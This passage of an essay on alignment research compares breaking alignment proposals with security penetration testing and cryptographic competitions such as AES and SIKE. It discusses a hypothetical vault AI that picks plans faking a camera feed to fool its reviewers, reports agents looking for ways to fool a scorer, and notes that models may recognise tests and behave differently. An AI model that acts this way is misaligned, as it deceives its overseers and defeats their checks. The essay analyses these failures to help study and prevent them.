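
- Engineers can swap neighbouring layers of a language model with little loss of performance. In a cryptographic protocol, swapping two steps usually ruins it.
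- Engineers can fine-tune a model for several tasks separately, then add the changes together to get one model that does them all. Nobody could safely combine encryption methods this way.
- Larger models tend to learn faster and be more robust, while larger programs are usually harder to secure.

These results show that a model's usual performance holds up under rough treatment, but they reveal little about the rare failures that someone trying to break the model looks for. Angell and colleagues, for example, sampled thousands of answers to each request and found rare harmful ones.

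Pope's stronger argument is that alignment lacks the adversaries that security faces. A defence that stops 99% of new attacks soon stops almost none, because attackers adapt to it. But if a training method gives an AI good values 99% of the time, gradient descent won't adapt to defeat it. Pope grants that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary, but replies that alignment research aims to avoid creating one, and that an AI which might exist later doesn't make today's work adversarial.

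Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, take a similar view. They see no reason to expect superintelligent AIs to operate in environments where inputs are chosen adversarially, so they consider the strange behaviour that jailbreaks cause in current models a poor guide to future behaviour. They also argue that developers can correct AI systems gradually, as engineers did with cars and planes.

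### Who searches for the flaw

A public chatbot, like a website, has attackers who search for its flaws. Pope accepts this, but says that the users are the adversaries and the model doesn't jailbreak itself. The comparison with security is harder to apply to a flaw that only the AI's own planning could find.

Suppose the vault's AI considers ten million plans, of which 10,000 protect the diamond and ten replace the camera's view with a convincing fake. If these 10,010 plans tie for the top score and the AI picks one of them at random, the chance of a fake is about 0.1%. But if the fakes score slightly higher, perhaps because the real camera is dusty and the simulated picture is perfect, an AI that always picks the highest-scoring plan will choose a fake every time.

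No part of this AI has the goal of deceiving anyone, which supports Yudkowsky's claim that optimisation is enough to find the flaw. But the search selects the fakes only if they score higher, so the existence of a search doesn't prove that the AI will find the flaw. A breaker should have to explain why training or planning would favour the bad case.

Pope might answer that an AI with good values would avoid plans that fool its reviewers, just as people avoid situations that would make them act badly. That is possible, but a developer can't assume the AI has good values when the proposal's purpose is to produce an AI that has them. OpenAI's agents also looked for ways to fool a scorer in July 2026, which is direct evidence that AI systems can search for weaknesses without an outside attacker.

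### Repair after release

Once the organisation that elspood tested encodes its text properly, every visitor gets the corrected page. Barnett and colleagues think language models have improved in a similar way. They write that between GPT-1 and GPT-5, OpenAI released models, observed problems and fixed them in later versions, and that the models became much easier to control.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that engineers can test their ideas only on AIs too weak to defeat humanity, and that the same ideas must then work the first time on an AI strong enough to do so. Barnett and colleagues reply that there will be many stages in between. Microsoft, for example, would be hard for anyone to shut down but couldn't take over the world. AIs of intermediate power could reveal problems while people can still correct them.

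Their reply is convincing against a sudden jump in power, and for faults that users notice, such as flattery. But gradual progress doesn't guarantee that the important faults will appear early. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of their essay argued that some dangerous behaviour may not appear, or may be trivial to counter, until systems are very capable. A fault can also appear early but go unnoticed. If a false video hides the theft from the vault, the owner has no reason to repair anything, however many intermediate versions there are.

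### Lower reliability or total failure

Students found a flaw in the Michigan Terminal System that let an ordinary user take over the whole machine. A flaw in an image classifier may only make it mistake some huskies for wolves. An alignment flaw could do either kind of damage, depending on what the AI controls.

An AI that is right 99.9% of the time makes about one mistake in 1,000 decisions. If it answers customers' questions for the imaginary pharmacy Fernhill, somebody can correct a wrong answer and apologise. But if it decides who may enter the vault, where one mistake loses the diamond, it has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 decisions without losing it, assuming mistakes are independent.

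This also affects how to read Pope's 99%. If 99 of every 100 trained AIs have good values, a developer who trains one AI faces a 1% risk. If a single AI behaves well in 99% of situations but its planning steers it towards the other 1%, the risk could be far higher. A scope should therefore state which kind of reliability the proposal is meant to provide and how much harm one failure could do.

### A target that changes

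Fernhill's testers can ask it not to update its website during the test. Developers can likewise freeze a trained model, but even a frozen model may recognise a test and behave differently, just as a password-locked model behaves differently when the prompt lacks the password. Developers also retrain models often, so a test result may apply to a version that nobody uses any more.

Ordinary software also changes, so security teams retest it after major updates. This practice carries over well to trained models. The text of an alignment proposal is easier to freeze than a website, but its claims may be about an AI more capable than any that exists, and a breaker who finds no flaw in the text has not tested that AI.

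### The case against penetrate and patch

Security specialists have long objected to their own practice of "penetrate and patch". The tiger teams of the 1970s almost always succeeded, which suggests that the designs they attacked were bad, and repairing the particular holes a team had used wouldn't make those designs good.

Marcus Ranum, who invented the proxy firewall, described the practice in a magazine from the computing association USENIX as "find a bug, fix a bug, find a bug, fix a bug", and in 2005 he listed it among the six dumbest ideas in computer security. Coding Horror's *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* summarises his alternative as building security from the inside. The security consultant Gary McGraw, quoted by the security training organisation SANS, wrote that passing a penetration test gives "very little assurance" that an application can resist attack, because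 no number of tests is clearly enough.

Testers often arrive when a product is nearly finished and a redesign would cost too much. They may then find one or two holes, which the company repairs and regards as proof of progress. METU's *Data Protection and Security*, a university course, lists four further problems:

- Developers can patch only the flaws they know about.
- A patch often introduces new flaws.
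- It often treats a symptom and leaves the cause.
- Users often don't install it.

The builder's changes to the vault proposal could easily become patches of this kind. For example, adding more known camera tricks to the training scenes would not stop the thorough human simulator. A fix that removed the need for reviewers to judge the video would be more like hashing the passwords.

Ranum's critics think he goes too far. Errata Security's *Why the "Pentrate and Patch" idea is not only great* (2008) calls the practice essential and objects to people repeating Ranum's essay to dismiss penetration testing altogether. The best defence of the practice comes from elspood's experience. The yearly filters were a bad repair, but elspood thinks collecting many such attacks may be how people discover the right repair. The Flaw Hypothesis Methodology's last step, generalising from a confirmed flaw, has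 the same purpose.

Redesigning systems to make whole classes of mistakes impossible also has limits. elspood spent years looking for ways to do this and found workable ones for only about 80% of web application vulnerabilities. One was to stop programmers from managing memory directly. elspood doubts that most AI researchers would accept comparable restrictions.

Formal proof might cover some of the rest. elspood's essay calls it impossible in general, but a commenter replied that a checker doesn't have to decide every case. It can approve some programs and reject others, and programmers can rewrite any it can't decide. elspood agreed. Alignment researchers, however, would first need to define formally what to prove.

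### Designs that survive public attack

Cryptographers have a better answer to the objection that testing never earns trust. In 1997, NIST invited designs for a new encryption standard, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). It accepted 15 in 1998, published them in full, and asked cryptographers everywhere to attack them. NIST named five finalists in 1999 and chose one, Rijndael, in 2000.

The competition avoided the worst of penetrate and patch because entrants could make only small changes between rounds, so they couldn't keep repairing a bad design. Entrants also had a strong reason to break their rivals' work, and cryptographers got credit for successful attacks, unlike the breakers in elspood's discussion. Nobody has published a practical attack on the full version of any of the five finalists. A 2011 attack on the shortest-key version of AES takes roughly a quarter of the work of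 trying every key, which is still far too slow to be practical.

SIKE shows the limits of the trust such a contest can justify. It was a method for two computers to agree on a secret key, designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. David Jao and Luca De Feo had published the underlying scheme in 2011, and SIKE entered a later NIST competition in 2017. On 5 July 2022, NIST advanced it to a fourth round for further study. At the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke the smallest proposed version in about an hour on a single processor core.

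In outline, the attack worked like this:

1. One side's secret is a route of 137 steps from one mathematical curve to another, with about three choices at each step. Trying every route would take about 3¹³⁷, or 10⁶⁵, attempts.
2. That side publishes the curve where its route ends. It also publishes where the route carries certain agreed points, because the other side needs them to calculate the shared key.
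3. With these extra points and a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, an attacker can check whether a guess about the first few steps is right.
4. The attacker keeps the correct steps and moves on to the next ones, so a few hundred checks replace 10⁶⁵ attempts.

Checking a secret one part at a time takes less effort than guessing it whole, but SIKE's designers had assumed that nobody could check part of its secret separately. AFL saves effort in the same way when a program compares four bytes one at a time.

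The attack came 11 years after the original scheme and nearly five after SIKE entered the competition. Kani's theorem was older than the scheme, so in principle somebody could have found the attack in 2011. Christophe Petit's work in 2017 was also a warning, because he used the extra points to break some unusual variants, although his method didn't work on SIKE itself. The attack probably took so long largely because few cryptographers knew the branch of geometry that Kani's theorem came from.

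The first attack relied on SIKE's special starting curve, but changing the curve would not have fixed the design. Within weeks, Damien Robert showed how to break the scheme from any starting curve. Other methods based on routes between curves survived because they don't publish the extra points that SIKE did.

Years of public attack without a break are some evidence that a design is secure. Suppose a design has a 50% chance of a fatal flaw, and that researchers have a 15% chance each year of finding the flaw if it exists. After 11 years without a break, the chance of a flaw falls to about 14%, or roughly one design in seven, so we should expect an occasional failure like SIKE's. The calculation is probably too optimistic, though, because it assumes each year's search is independent of the others. If the same specialists keep trying similar ideas, later years add less evidence.

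The maturity of the field also matters. In early 2022, a practical attack broke Rainbow, a finalist in the same competition as SIKE, so at least two of the 15 third-round designs failed that year. The AES finalists used techniques that cryptographers understood much better. Alignment proposals are closer to SIKE in this respect, but they lack a clear test of whether an attack has succeeded. With SIKE, anyone could check whether Castryck and Decru had recovered the key.

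When a proposal has survived several years of criticism, developers should therefore ask which fields the critics came from and whether any of its assumptions resembles SIKE's extra points. A widely read AI breaker might help connect distant fields. GiveWell's AI critics helped in this way with unfamiliar literature, but that was much easier than finding Castryck and Decru's attack.

Developers can also limit the damage from a flaw that everyone has missed. When Google and Cloudflare tried SIKE on real internet connections in 2019, they combined it with an established method, so an eavesdropper would have had to break both. Similarly, the vault's owner could add a guard who checks the diamond by hand, but this helps only if the AI can't fool the guard with the same trick that fools the camera.
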